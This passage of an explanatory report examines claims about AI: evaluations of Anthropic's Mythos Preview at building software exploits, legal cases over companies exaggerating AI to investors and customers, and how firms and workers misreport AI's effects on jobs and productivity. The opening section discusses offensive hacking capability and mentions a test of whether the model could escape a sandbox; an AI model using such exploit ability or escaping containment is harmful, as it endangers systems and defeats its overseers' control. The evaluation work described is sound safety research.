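OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then also finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was generally available and no catastrophe had followed, so sceptics asked why Anthropic was restricting access to an apparently equal model. Their comparison was right for the early version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested, but Glasswing partners received a stronger version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in a May retest, the newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in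 3 of 10.

Six successes against three is weak evidence on its own, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The second simulation strengthens the case, because no other model had finished it.

In June, Epoch AI used a variant of the ECI method to combine about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into one scale. The later version of Mythos Preview reached a level in April that the trend since early 2025 predicted for November. That put it about seven months ahead, though the 90% interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months, and the early version of Mythos Preview scored very close to it.

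Newport described a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on CyberGym, an older benchmark, as solid but incremental progress. But Epoch AI suspects that the best models have effectively reached CyberGym's ceiling, in which case the benchmark can't show how large the advance was.

Newer tests show a much larger gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while no other model reached it on any flaw in the standard setup. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Academic researchers led the work on both benchmarks, but Anthropic ran its own models on them. ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts afterwards. Epoch AI's seven-month estimate relies heavily on these two benchmarks, AISI's simulations and a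 fourth test that Anthropic helped to create, so AISI's results are especially valuable as an outside check.

Epoch AI was much less sure about *finding* flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million of usage, so spending on the search also rose. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on an old model and finds 10 flaws, then spends $100,000 on a new one and finds 100. The cost per flaw is the same, and the old model might have done nearly as well with the larger budget. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage here is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. That would still be useful, because people have to check every warning.

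### Which claims held up

Anthropic's claim of a large advance in building exploits held up well. Its claim to have found thousands of serious flaws probably did too, even after reviewers downgraded many of them. The critics who dismissed the model as marketing were wrong about exploits, and few of their tests had measured the model's ability to build them.

Anthropic's announcement was too broad because it presented finding flaws and exploiting them as a single leap. Carlini and colleagues were more careful, and advised software makers to start searching with publicly available models because these were already very good at finding flaws. The 72.4% figure was accurate, but the test ran without Firefox's main defences and could not support the much broader conclusion that the figure encouraged.

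None of this shows an intent to deceive. Anthropic disclosed the 4.4% result in the system card, along with the model's failure to find any new way out of a properly configured sandbox. Some of the overstatement may have been sincere. Anthropic wrote that in the first weeks of internal use, people claimed several times that Mythos had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company checked, the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind.

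The evidence up to June 2026 doesn't settle how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, or how it would do against a well-defended network. To answer the first question, an outsider could give Mythos and an older model the same unscanned code, tools and budget, then have reviewers check a random sample of each model's warnings without knowing which model produced them. Access became easier in October, when Anthropic opened its models' strongest hacking abilities to security professionals who pass its checks, though the models on offer include Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model people argued about in April.

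## Does the law deter companies from exaggerating their AI to investors and customers?

Anthropic builds its own models, but many companies that sell AI products rent a model from a developer and build software around it. Outsiders usually see only the finished product, so "AI-powered" could mean that the company trained a model, that it pays for someone else's, or that people in another country do most of the work. *AI washing* means falsely crediting AI with a product's features, a company's results or (as some employers may do) its job cuts.

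Investors would value these arrangements very differently if they could tell them apart. Suppose a company charges restaurants 50 cents for each order its system takes, and diners get the same food whether software or a remote worker takes the order. Software costs 10 cents per order, so the company earns 40 cents and its profits rise as it grows. A remote worker costs 70 cents per order, so the company loses 20 cents each time and growth makes the losses worse. A company that rents its technology also depends on a supplier that could raise the price or end the contract.

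### Sales talk and false statements

American courts treat vague praise, which lawyers call *puffery*, differently from a specific false statement. A reasonable investor isn't supposed to rely on a phrase like "revolutionary AI", and nobody could prove it false. Investors sued General Motors over statements that its Cruise cars were "safer than human drivers" and truly "driverless". According to Shah, Riper and Nasta's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, the court dismissed some of the claims as puffery but let the investors pursue the claim that Cruise had misrepresented how much human oversight its cars needed. An outsider with access to the company's records could check how much oversight they needed.

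The law gives a cautious company a reason to stay vague. The company takes a much greater legal risk by saying that its software handles 95% of orders without human help than by saying that its software is transforming restaurants.

Vague wording doesn't always protect a company, though. Under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, a company selling shares may not leave out an important fact if doing so makes its other statements misleading. A company can break this rule even by using the word "our", as in the case of Presto Automation.

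### People doing the work of AI

Presto sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto called the system "our technology" in documents for investors, according to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares. But until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto.

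Presto then introduced its own version and wrote that Presto Voice "eliminat[es] human order taking". Its software only turned speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. Presto began testing a better version in June 2023, but it still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

Presto also told investors that the system had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. Presto counted any order that needed no help from the restaurant's staff, including orders that workers overseas had helped with. It later disclosed that its own technology averaged 85% even by this definition.

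Some of Presto's executives saw the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that the company was giving investors the 95% figure without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". But the SEC relied on a rule that a company can break through negligence alone, so its order doesn't establish that Presto meant to deceive anyone. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the rules again and, after considering Presto's poor finances, imposed no fine.

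The SEC had brought its first AI-washing cases ten months earlier, against two investment advisers. Delphia claimed that its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia didn't have the AI it described and that Global Predictions had made false claims about its use of AI. Delphia and Global Predictions paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the findings.

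Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate, could go to prison if convicted of defrauding investors. He told them that Nate's AI completed online purchases "without human intervention", except in a few unusual cases. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, federal prosecutors in New York allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders. They also allege that Saniger restricted access to the screen that displayed the rate and called the data a trade secret. He raised over $42 million, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025).

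Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), his is the first case about AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. Courts have therefore had little chance to define the limits of the law on AI washing.

Quinn Emanuel also describes the case of Kubient, an advertising company that claimed in its offering documents that its AI stopped about 300% more fraud than rival products. The SEC alleged that Kubient had no data to support the claim. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. But prosecutors called the case an accounting fraud, so the sentence doesn't show how severely exaggerating AI would be punished on its own.

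### What sellers owe their customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deals with misleading claims to customers. DoNotPay sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer", but according to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and tell its subscribers about the settlement, and it may not repeat the claim without evidence.

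Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and said it had developed the tool using varied material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool could effectively classify only academic writing. Its accuracy on other text was about 53%, according to Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising*. Workado must now have and keep reliable evidence for any claim about how well such a tool works.

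Orders like these make the seller pay for testing, which eases the free-rider problem among customers. If a company claims that its robot lawyer is as good as a human one but has no evidence, the FTC doesn't have to prove that the robot is worse.

In a larger case, the FTC alleged that Air AI claimed its "conversational AI" could replace customer service staff and also help buyers make large sums. The company agreed in March 2026 to an $18 million judgment. Because it and its owners couldn't pay, the FTC will collect only $50,000, less than 0.3% of the total. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities.

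Cox Media Group and two marketing firms advertised a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used conversations picked up by people's smart devices to target advertisements. The FTC found that the service used no voice data. Cox agreed to pay $880,000, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). The companies had exaggerated an ability that many people would find alarming, presumably because advertisers would pay for it.

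The FTC has promised to keep bringing cases about deceptive AI marketing, and in 2026 it also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. But DLA Piper (2026) counted only three new cases of this kind between April 2025 and February 2026, so a small seller that exaggerates probably won't hear from the agency.

### Shareholders' lawsuits

Shareholders can also sue together, in a *class action*, over statements that misled them. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, counts 87 securities class actions over statements about AI from 2021 to the first quarter of 2026. The yearly number fell from 14 in 2021 to 13 in 2022 and 9 in 2023, before rising to 23 in 2024 and dipping to 21 in 2025.

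Only 37 of the 87 suits allege AI washing. The most common allegation, in 67 suits, is that a company misled investors about demand for its AI products or how much money those products would make. For example, shareholders accused CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, of understating the risk of relying on a single data-centre supplier. That risk is unrelated to what an AI system can do. *Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026) describes a similar shift in the disputes, from whether a company's AI exists to whether it improves the business.

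Shah and colleagues, who work for another consulting firm, found 51 suits from 2020 to 2025, 33 of which alleged AI washing. The totals differ partly because the two teams used different inclusion rules. For instance, CRA counted a suit against the health company Sema4, but Shah and colleagues removed it because they found no allegations specific to AI. Both firms sell their expertise to parties in such disputes, so they have a reason to present these disputes as a growing problem.

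Neither count measures how common exaggeration is. Suppose one in ten companies that talk about their AI exaggerates it, and lawyers sue a fixed share of those that do. If twice as many companies talk about their AI, the number of suits will double even though companies are no less honest. Lawyers also look for falling share prices, because shareholders need a loss to sue over. A company that exaggerates may therefore never be sued if its shares keep rising, and an honest company may be sued after its shares collapse. Private companies like Nate have no publicly traded shares, so they hardly appear in these counts.

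A lawsuit is only an accusation, and in the first nine major rulings in AI cases, up to mid-2025, the courts dismissed at least part of every suit, according to an analysis cited by Shah and colleagues. By January 2026, eight cases had settled, for a median of about $4 million and a maximum of $189 million. The median for securities class actions in general is nearly $13 million, but eight cases are too few to establish a typical amount.

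### When exaggeration pays

The threat of punishment deters a company that weighs costs against benefits only if

$$p \times F > G,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the company gets caught and punished, $F$ is what this would cost it (including legal fees and lost business) and $G$ is what it gains by exaggerating.

Presto received about $49.8 million from a share sale in September 2022 and raised about $9.5 million more in May 2023. Investors would probably have provided much of this anyway. As a rough calculation, suppose a tenth of it, or $5.9 million, depended on the false statements, and Presto thought it had a one in four chance of getting caught. Getting caught would then have to cost Presto more than $23.6 million to deter it. At the same odds, a penalty the size of Delphia's would deter a company only if it stood to gain less than about $56,000.

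Raising the fines might not help much. If a company's technology catches up with its claims, investors make money and probably nobody investigates. If the technology fails, somebody may investigate, but by then the company may have no money left to pay a fine. Presto and Air AI were both in this position. Penalties for executives are harder to escape, because a company's bankruptcy doesn't cancel a prison sentence. Saniger's trial therefore matters more for deterrence than any of the fines so far.

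Nobody knows the value of $p$, since undetected exaggerations don't appear in any records. It must depend a lot on who can contradict the claim. According to a lawsuit that CRA describes, Richtech Robotics announced a partnership with Microsoft on January 27, 2026, and two days later an article reported Microsoft's denial. Shareholders of Innodata allege that it exaggerated its AI expertise for nearly five years before the truth came out. Microsoft could contradict Richtech quickly because it knew whether it had a partnership, but outsiders couldn't easily see how much of Innodata's work people did by hand.

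Presto corrected its filings only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, so the law changed what the company told investors, but too late for those who had already bought shares. To test whether enforcement deters other companies, researchers could compare the accuracy of checkable AI claims before and after the SEC's first cases in March 2024, at companies the SEC regulates and at similar companies abroad.

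### Understatement, and selling shares to the public

Investor protection law does much less to deter companies from understating their AI's capabilities. Section 17(a)(2) covers false statements that help a seller of shares obtain money, and a company rarely raises more money by making its product sound worse. Understatement can sometimes benefit a company financially, such as when it wants to buy back its own shares cheaply. Investors who sold too early because of a false statement can sue under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. But if a developer falsely persuades a regulator that its model is useless to hackers, the public bears the risk, and shareholders may lose nothing.

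Only one of CRA's 87 suits alleges that a company hid its use of AI. In that suit, shareholders accuse CVS, a health company, of secretly using AI to deny care to elderly patients. Another 24 suits allege that companies disclosed AI risks poorly, so companies can also be sued for some understatements of danger. If a developer knows that the government could force its model off the market because of the model's hacking ability, omitting this from a report to investors might mislead them about future revenue.

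Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026. Private developers also have to be truthful with investors, and Nate was still private when Saniger allegedly deceived its backers. But a public offering makes it easier for investors to sue. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue over an important false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to mislead them, whereas Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires them to show that it acted knowingly or recklessly.

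Investors' damages can be far larger than the SEC's fines against Delphia and Global Predictions. Suppose a company sells 10 million shares at $50 each, and the price falls to $30 when investors learn that a claim in the offering documents was false. The buyers could seek up to $20 a share, or $200 million in total, though the company would owe less if it could show that something else caused part of the fall. Even a 10% chance of paying the full amount would be an expected cost of $20 million.

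A listed company must also report regularly and have procedures for checking what it reports. Presto had no such procedures, and the SEC found that nobody there was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. For a listed AI developer, even a benchmark score in a launch announcement could lead to a lawsuit if it moves the share price. That risk is a reason to check scores carefully, but also to publish fewer exact scores and more puffery, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

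## What do companies that use AI gain by misreporting its effects?

A company that uses AI but doesn't sell it, such as an insurer or a shampoo maker, can also face a shareholder lawsuit if it exaggerates what AI has done for its business. But most reports about AI at work never reach a shareholder. Workers tell managers how much they use it, managers tell executives whether it is helping, and executives tell investors, staff and governments what has changed. At each step, the people receiving the report can reward a particular answer.

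### Cheerful calls and gloomy filings

The Irish Times' *Top companies keep talking about AI* (2025) carries a Financial Times analysis of what the large American companies in the S&P 500 said about AI on earnings calls with investors and in the annual reports they must file with the SEC. Over a year, 374 of them mentioned AI on calls, and 87% of the calls were wholly positive about it. In the filings, more than half of the 500 named cybersecurity as a risk of AI, and the next most common worry was that their AI projects would fail. Coca-Cola expressed excitement about AI on a call in February 2025, although its key use was making a television commercial.

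A company sounding gloomier about AI in its filings than elsewhere is weak evidence that it shades its claims for different audiences. The law requires companies to describe risks in their filings but not benefits, so even an honest company would sound gloomier there. Comparing what a company tells each audience about a single measure, such as the hours of work that AI saved, would be more informative.

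Companies have since become more specific. Morgan Stanley found that 25% of S&P 500 companies cited measurable benefits from AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits*. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. The two figures cover different companies and measure different things, so both could be right. But investors have begun to favour companies that use AI well, so executives have a new reason to mention benefits that their companies may have had for some time.

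### Job cuts blamed on AI

Executives have to explain layoffs, and saying that AI can do the work makes a company look well run, whereas admitting that it hired too many people is embarrassing. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Oxford Economics, a research firm, suspected in January 2026 that some firms were citing AI to make their layoffs look better.

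In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble, according to NJBIA's *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs*. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* reports that only 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles. Emphasising a real but minor reason isn't quite lying, though, and Resume.org, a careers site, has its own incentive to publish surprising results because they bring it more publicity.

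The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. US employers tied 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Challenger records the reasons employers give and doesn't verify them. It also counts announcements, some of which never turn into job losses.

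This count is not a reliable measure of what AI can do, because a few large announcements can move the total. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 job cuts in October and 20,992 in November, but AI did not improve nearly that much in a month. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that makers of consumer products alone announced 16,807 cuts in November for all reasons. One of them, Procter & Gamble, gave AI as one of several reasons for a plan to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030.

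"Because of AI" can also mean very different things:

- **Software already does the work.** When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its co-founder Jack Dorsey said that a much smaller team could do more with the tools it was building.
- **The company hopes that software will do the work.** In a Harvard Business Review survey of over 1,000 executives in December 2025, more than 600 said they had made layoffs in anticipation of what AI would be able to do. Only 2% had made large layoffs because of what it was already doing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100 percent increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading*. (The contrast is a little unfair, since the 2% leaves out smaller layoffs.)
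- **The company needs money to spend on AI.** The software maker Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 jobs would help "self-fund further investment in AI".

Block's explanation, if true, is evidence about what current AI can do, unlike Atlassian's, which is evidence about its budget. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune that if you read past the headline of an AI layoff, the company often says only that it *expects* AI to cover the work.

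It isn't clear that companies benefit from blaming job cuts on AI. The Financial Times found that fewer than half of such announcements over the past year led to a higher share price the next day, according to a 2026 report in The Irish Times. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. But many of these were software companies whose shares had already fallen on fears about AI, so the figures don't show that blaming AI hurt them. Testing that would require a comparison with similar companies that cut similar numbers of jobs and gave another reason. Executives may also blame AI because they think investors like to hear it, even if they are wrong about that.

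Business leaders describe much smaller effects in surveys, where no share price is at stake. A working paper cited in the same report found that executives in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce their headcount by only 0.7% over three years. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* reports that 75% of business leaders in a 2025 survey by the consultancy agreed that AI isn't a replacement for employees. In the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses, 5% said AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that the effect on total employment is probably small so far.

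Layoff announcements could also miss some of AI's real effects, because a company that stops hiring junior programmers doesn't announce a layoff. SIEPR describes a clear fall in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but it began around 2022, when AI was still weak and interest rates were rising. AI is a more plausible cause of the declines since 2024.

The incentive to credit AI may also be weakening. In an August 2026 poll, 61% of American adults said AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) reported that month that talk of replacing workers was becoming risky for executives. Employers blamed AI for few job cuts between August and October. Challenger's count could have fallen because employers changed their wording, even if AI was doing just as much work. The rebound in November suggests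 that any such caution was brief or didn't extend to insurers and makers of household goods.

### The box that nobody ticked

Employers in New York have to notify the state 90 days before a large layoff. Since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none blamed AI or automation, according to The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

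This zero and the 112,000 cover different sets of layoffs, so they don't show that employers tell investors one thing and the state another. Challenger counts job cuts across the whole country, while New York counts notices from employers in one state. Many cuts don't require a notice. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains that a mass layoff counts if it affects at least 250 full-time employees within 30 days, or at least 25 if they make up a third of those at the site. A company could cut ten people at each of twenty offices without having to file a notice. Many of the notices also came from 2025, before most of the layoffs that employers have blamed on AI.

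Could the zero be chance? Employers blamed AI for about 4.7% of announced US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025. If each of 160 notices had had a 4.7% chance of a tick, the chance of no ticks would have been

$$(1 - 0.047)^{160} \approx 0.0005,$$

or about one in 2,000. But a few big employers can account for many of the jobs in Challenger's count, so AI's share of *notices* should be smaller than its share of jobs. If the true share was 1%, the chance of no ticks rises to about 20%. So the zero is surprising if AI layoffs were spread evenly among employers, and fairly unremarkable if they came from a handful of companies.

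The form is also confusing. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, but The National Law Review points out that the legislature never amended the law itself, so employers may think it is optional. Nobody has defined "automation" for them or said whether it must be the only cause of the job cuts. An employer could honestly leave the box empty if it cut jobs to pay for data centres or because it hoped to automate the work later.

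A company that did replace people with software might also leave the box empty to avoid trouble. Ticking it would create a public record for journalists, unions and legislators to use, and the company would gain nothing. The notices can't show how often companies do this.

Later filings haven't settled the question. In December, Giella (2026) repeated in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no New York notice had cited AI. But Giella says this covers "the year since" the change, so the count may date from the spring and miss the summer and autumn layoffs. Connecticut began asking employers a similar question in October 2026. California will do so from July 2027, under a law that covers layoffs caused by AI or other automated technology, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

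A fairer test would follow individual layoffs. A researcher could list employers that publicly said AI had taken over particular jobs in New York, then check the layoff notices for those jobs. If an employer had left the box unchecked, confusion about the form would be a much less convincing excuse.

### Sixty trillion tokens

Executives who have promised investors an AI transformation want to see their staff using AI, and tokens are the easiest measure of use to count. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by the number of tokens they used and listed the top 250. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that total usage passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 24 million tokens per person per day, far more than anyone could read. A large total doesn't prove waste, because an AI agent rereads the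 same files many times while it works. But engineers at Meta told Gergely of *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, that many colleagues were running agents that achieved little or nothing, and that people near the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work.

At Anthropic's list prices, the tokens would have cost about $900 million, or more than $10,000 per employee for the month, though Meta presumably pays less. The leaderboard was taken down after The Information wrote about it.

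Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, writes that Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect their performance reviews. Several employees worried that managers were watching the counts anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

Some employees inflate their AI use just to avoid standing out. A fairly new Microsoft engineer who was worried about job security told Gergely about asking an AI agent questions that the documentation already answered, and having it build prototypes only to throw them away. At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers their spending next to a minimum expected amount, $170 across two coding tools. Because they could also look up their colleagues' spending, many aimed for slightly above the average.

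These employees really used the tokens, so the counts were accurate, but they stopped being a good guide to useful work once people were trying to raise them, as Goodhart's law predicts. An executive who then tells investors that AI use has tripled may be giving them an accurate figure that means very little. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all invest heavily in AI, so they can also use high internal usage to help sell it.

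A leaderboard doesn't have to work this way. Shopify built one in 2025, and its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are building, which makes useful work harder to fake. The company has since renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off access when someone's spending suddenly jumps.

There is less direct evidence about the managers in between. A manager who asked for an AI budget will find it awkward to report that the money was wasted, and executives who want good news may not ask many questions. Aditya Challapally, who led a study of workplace AI at the MIT Media Lab, told the Financial Times that executives would often call an internal tool "very successful" when employees weren't using it at all. That is one researcher's impression, and it doesn't show that anyone misled the executives, who may have assumed that a tool they had paid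 for was in use.

### Workers who hide their AI use

Other workers have a reason to underreport their AI use. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll ran four experiments with about 4,400 people. Participants who imagined using an AI tool at work expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent than if they had used other software, and they were less willing to tell their managers about it. When other participants read descriptions of employees who got help from AI, from another source or from nobody, they did judge the AI users to be lazier and less competent.

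In a simulated hiring task, managers who rarely used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, while managers who used it often tended to prefer candidates who did. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job. If those results hold outside the laboratory, workers should have less reason to hide their AI use as more of their managers use it. However, the managers in the study were judging imaginary employees, and a manager who has worked with someone for years has better evidence of whether they are lazy.

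In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. Employees may fear what their colleagues will think. Some employers also ban the tools, and a worker who finishes a day's work by lunchtime may not want the boss to know.

The same person can face pressure both to inflate their AI use and to hide it. An engineer can build a pointless prototype with AI to raise the usage shown on the company's dashboard, then not disclose that AI wrote half of an important report. The company counts the prototype but misses the report, and it can't tell which kind of error is larger overall.

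### Do users know how much AI helps them?

Even workers with no reason to hide or exaggerate AI's effect on their work may misjudge it. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

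The programmers weren't trying to impress a boss, so this was probably an honest mistake. A manager could therefore average the team's sincere estimates, pass the result on unchanged, and still mislead the executive.

The 19% figure is out of date. It comes from 16 programmers who knew their projects very well and used tools that are now nearly two years old. METR started a larger study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In its raw results, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for the new ones, though neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. METR (2026) warned in February that these figures were unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they were keeping some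 tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

Suppose, for example, that AI saves a programmer 10% of the time on seven tasks and 80% on three others of the same length, an average of 31%. If the programmer keeps those three out of the study, the measured saving is only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people, and some programmers couldn't say how long a task had taken because they did other work while an agent ran. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

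It then surveyed 349 technical workers. In the results, published in May 2026, they said AI had made them a median of 3 times faster. Their estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. The difference makes sense, because a researcher who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked thirty times faster, but the chart may not have been worth making.

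METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from only two, and concluded that both were overstating the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial and may have corrected for the usual tendency to overestimate AI's help. Alternatively, they may have corrected too much, or AI may help less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. But METR is well known for finding that people overestimate AI's help, so its staff may not be entirely neutral either.

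For future surveys inside AI companies, METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may have a better view of what a team produces, instead of the workers. That could reduce honest mistakes. But a manager whose budget depends on the answer has more reason to distort it than an anonymous programmer does, so it would help to ask managers who didn't choose the tools.

### A quarter of firms, or half of workers?

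Surveys seem to give very different estimates of how many people use AI, which makes it easy to find one to support almost any argument. The estimates differ mostly because surveys have different respondents and define use differently.

| Survey | Who answers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses of all sizes | Any use of AI by the business | About 25% |
| Gallup | US employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
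| Gallup | US employees | Daily use at work | 16% |
| McKinsey | People at companies | Any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported the Census figure in December 2026. Gallup's figures come from *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) and cover the third quarter of the year. Someone can make AI sound universal by quoting Gallup's 53%, or marginal by quoting the 16% from the same survey.

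The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one business each, which lowers its figure for AI use because large companies are more likely to use AI. For example, a group of 100 firms might include 90 with 5 workers each and 10 with 500 each. If 16 of the small firms and 9 of the large ones use AI, then 25% of firms use it, but those firms employ 84% of the workers. SIEPR cites Federal Reserve research in which the gaps between surveys narrowed considerably once each was weighted by employment. This is good evidence that method explains the differences more than dishonesty does.

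In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI to produce goods or services and began asking about any use. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no in October and yes in December. A chart that spans the change will therefore overstate the growth in AI use.

The publishers have different interests too. The Census Bureau has no AI products or advice to sell, while Gallup and McKinsey both advise employers. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, finds that over half of its customers pay for AI, but acknowledges that they aren't typical businesses. Having an interest doesn't make a publisher's figures wrong, and McKinsey's flat 37% does little to promote AI.

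Concealed use probably adds to the gap between surveys of firms and surveys of workers. SIEPR cites a household survey in which over 40% of employed people said they used AI at work. The person who fills in a firm's Census form can report only the use they know about, and some workers may not have told them.

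## Do consultants and journalists correct the claims they pass on?

Few executives read the Census Bureau's tables. They are more likely to see the numbers on a consultant's slide or in a news article, after someone else has chosen which ones to mention. A careful consultant or reporter could catch a bad claim, but they don't always have a reason to.

### What consultants sell

A consultancy charges for projects, so it earns more when clients believe they must act on AI and need help to do it. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had revenue of $14.4 billion in 2025, a quarter of it from AI work (Bloomberg Government, *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue*, 2026). The Miami Herald reports that BCG's chief executive expected the share to reach roughly 40% by 2026. Bain attributes about 30% of its consulting business to AI and other technology, and expects that to reach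 50% in the coming years. These shares aren't comparable because each firm decides what counts as AI work, and a firm could raise its share by relabelling ordinary software projects.

The large consultancies also have partnerships with AI developers. Google has one with Accenture, Deloitte and McKinsey, backed by a $750 million fund, to get companies using its technology faster. OpenAI announced a similar Frontier Alliance in February 2026, and Bain is taking part in OpenAI's new Deployment Company. *How Google’s partnership with consultants could derail enterprise AI adoption*, written by a consultant at another firm for Fast Company Middle East, argues that clients need advisers who keep them free to switch models, while these advisers now gain by selling one supplier's products. The complaint is reasonable, though the writer competes with these firms and is allowed to sell Xerox products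 to clients. How serious the conflict is depends mostly on whether a consultancy earns more when its client picks the partner's model, which a client can ask about before hiring one.

McKinsey's announcement of its joint group with Google Cloud shows how advice and advertising can be hard to tell apart. Under a heading about "proven results", it includes a forecast for the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, where a programme "is expected to" add more than $360 million to earnings by 2027.

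Consultants can also win business with cautious claims about AI. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, tells clients that most layoffs blamed on AI are really about money, then invites them to book a guidance session. McKinsey is also fairly restrained in its 2026 research on productivity, where it describes the gains from AI as real but dependent on conditions that tend to involve redesigning how a company works. Consultants sell help with that redesign, so "AI will transform your industry" and "your AI project will fail without a proper plan" can lead a client to buy the same service, though this doesn't make either message false.

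### Fifty-seven per cent of hours, six per cent of jobs

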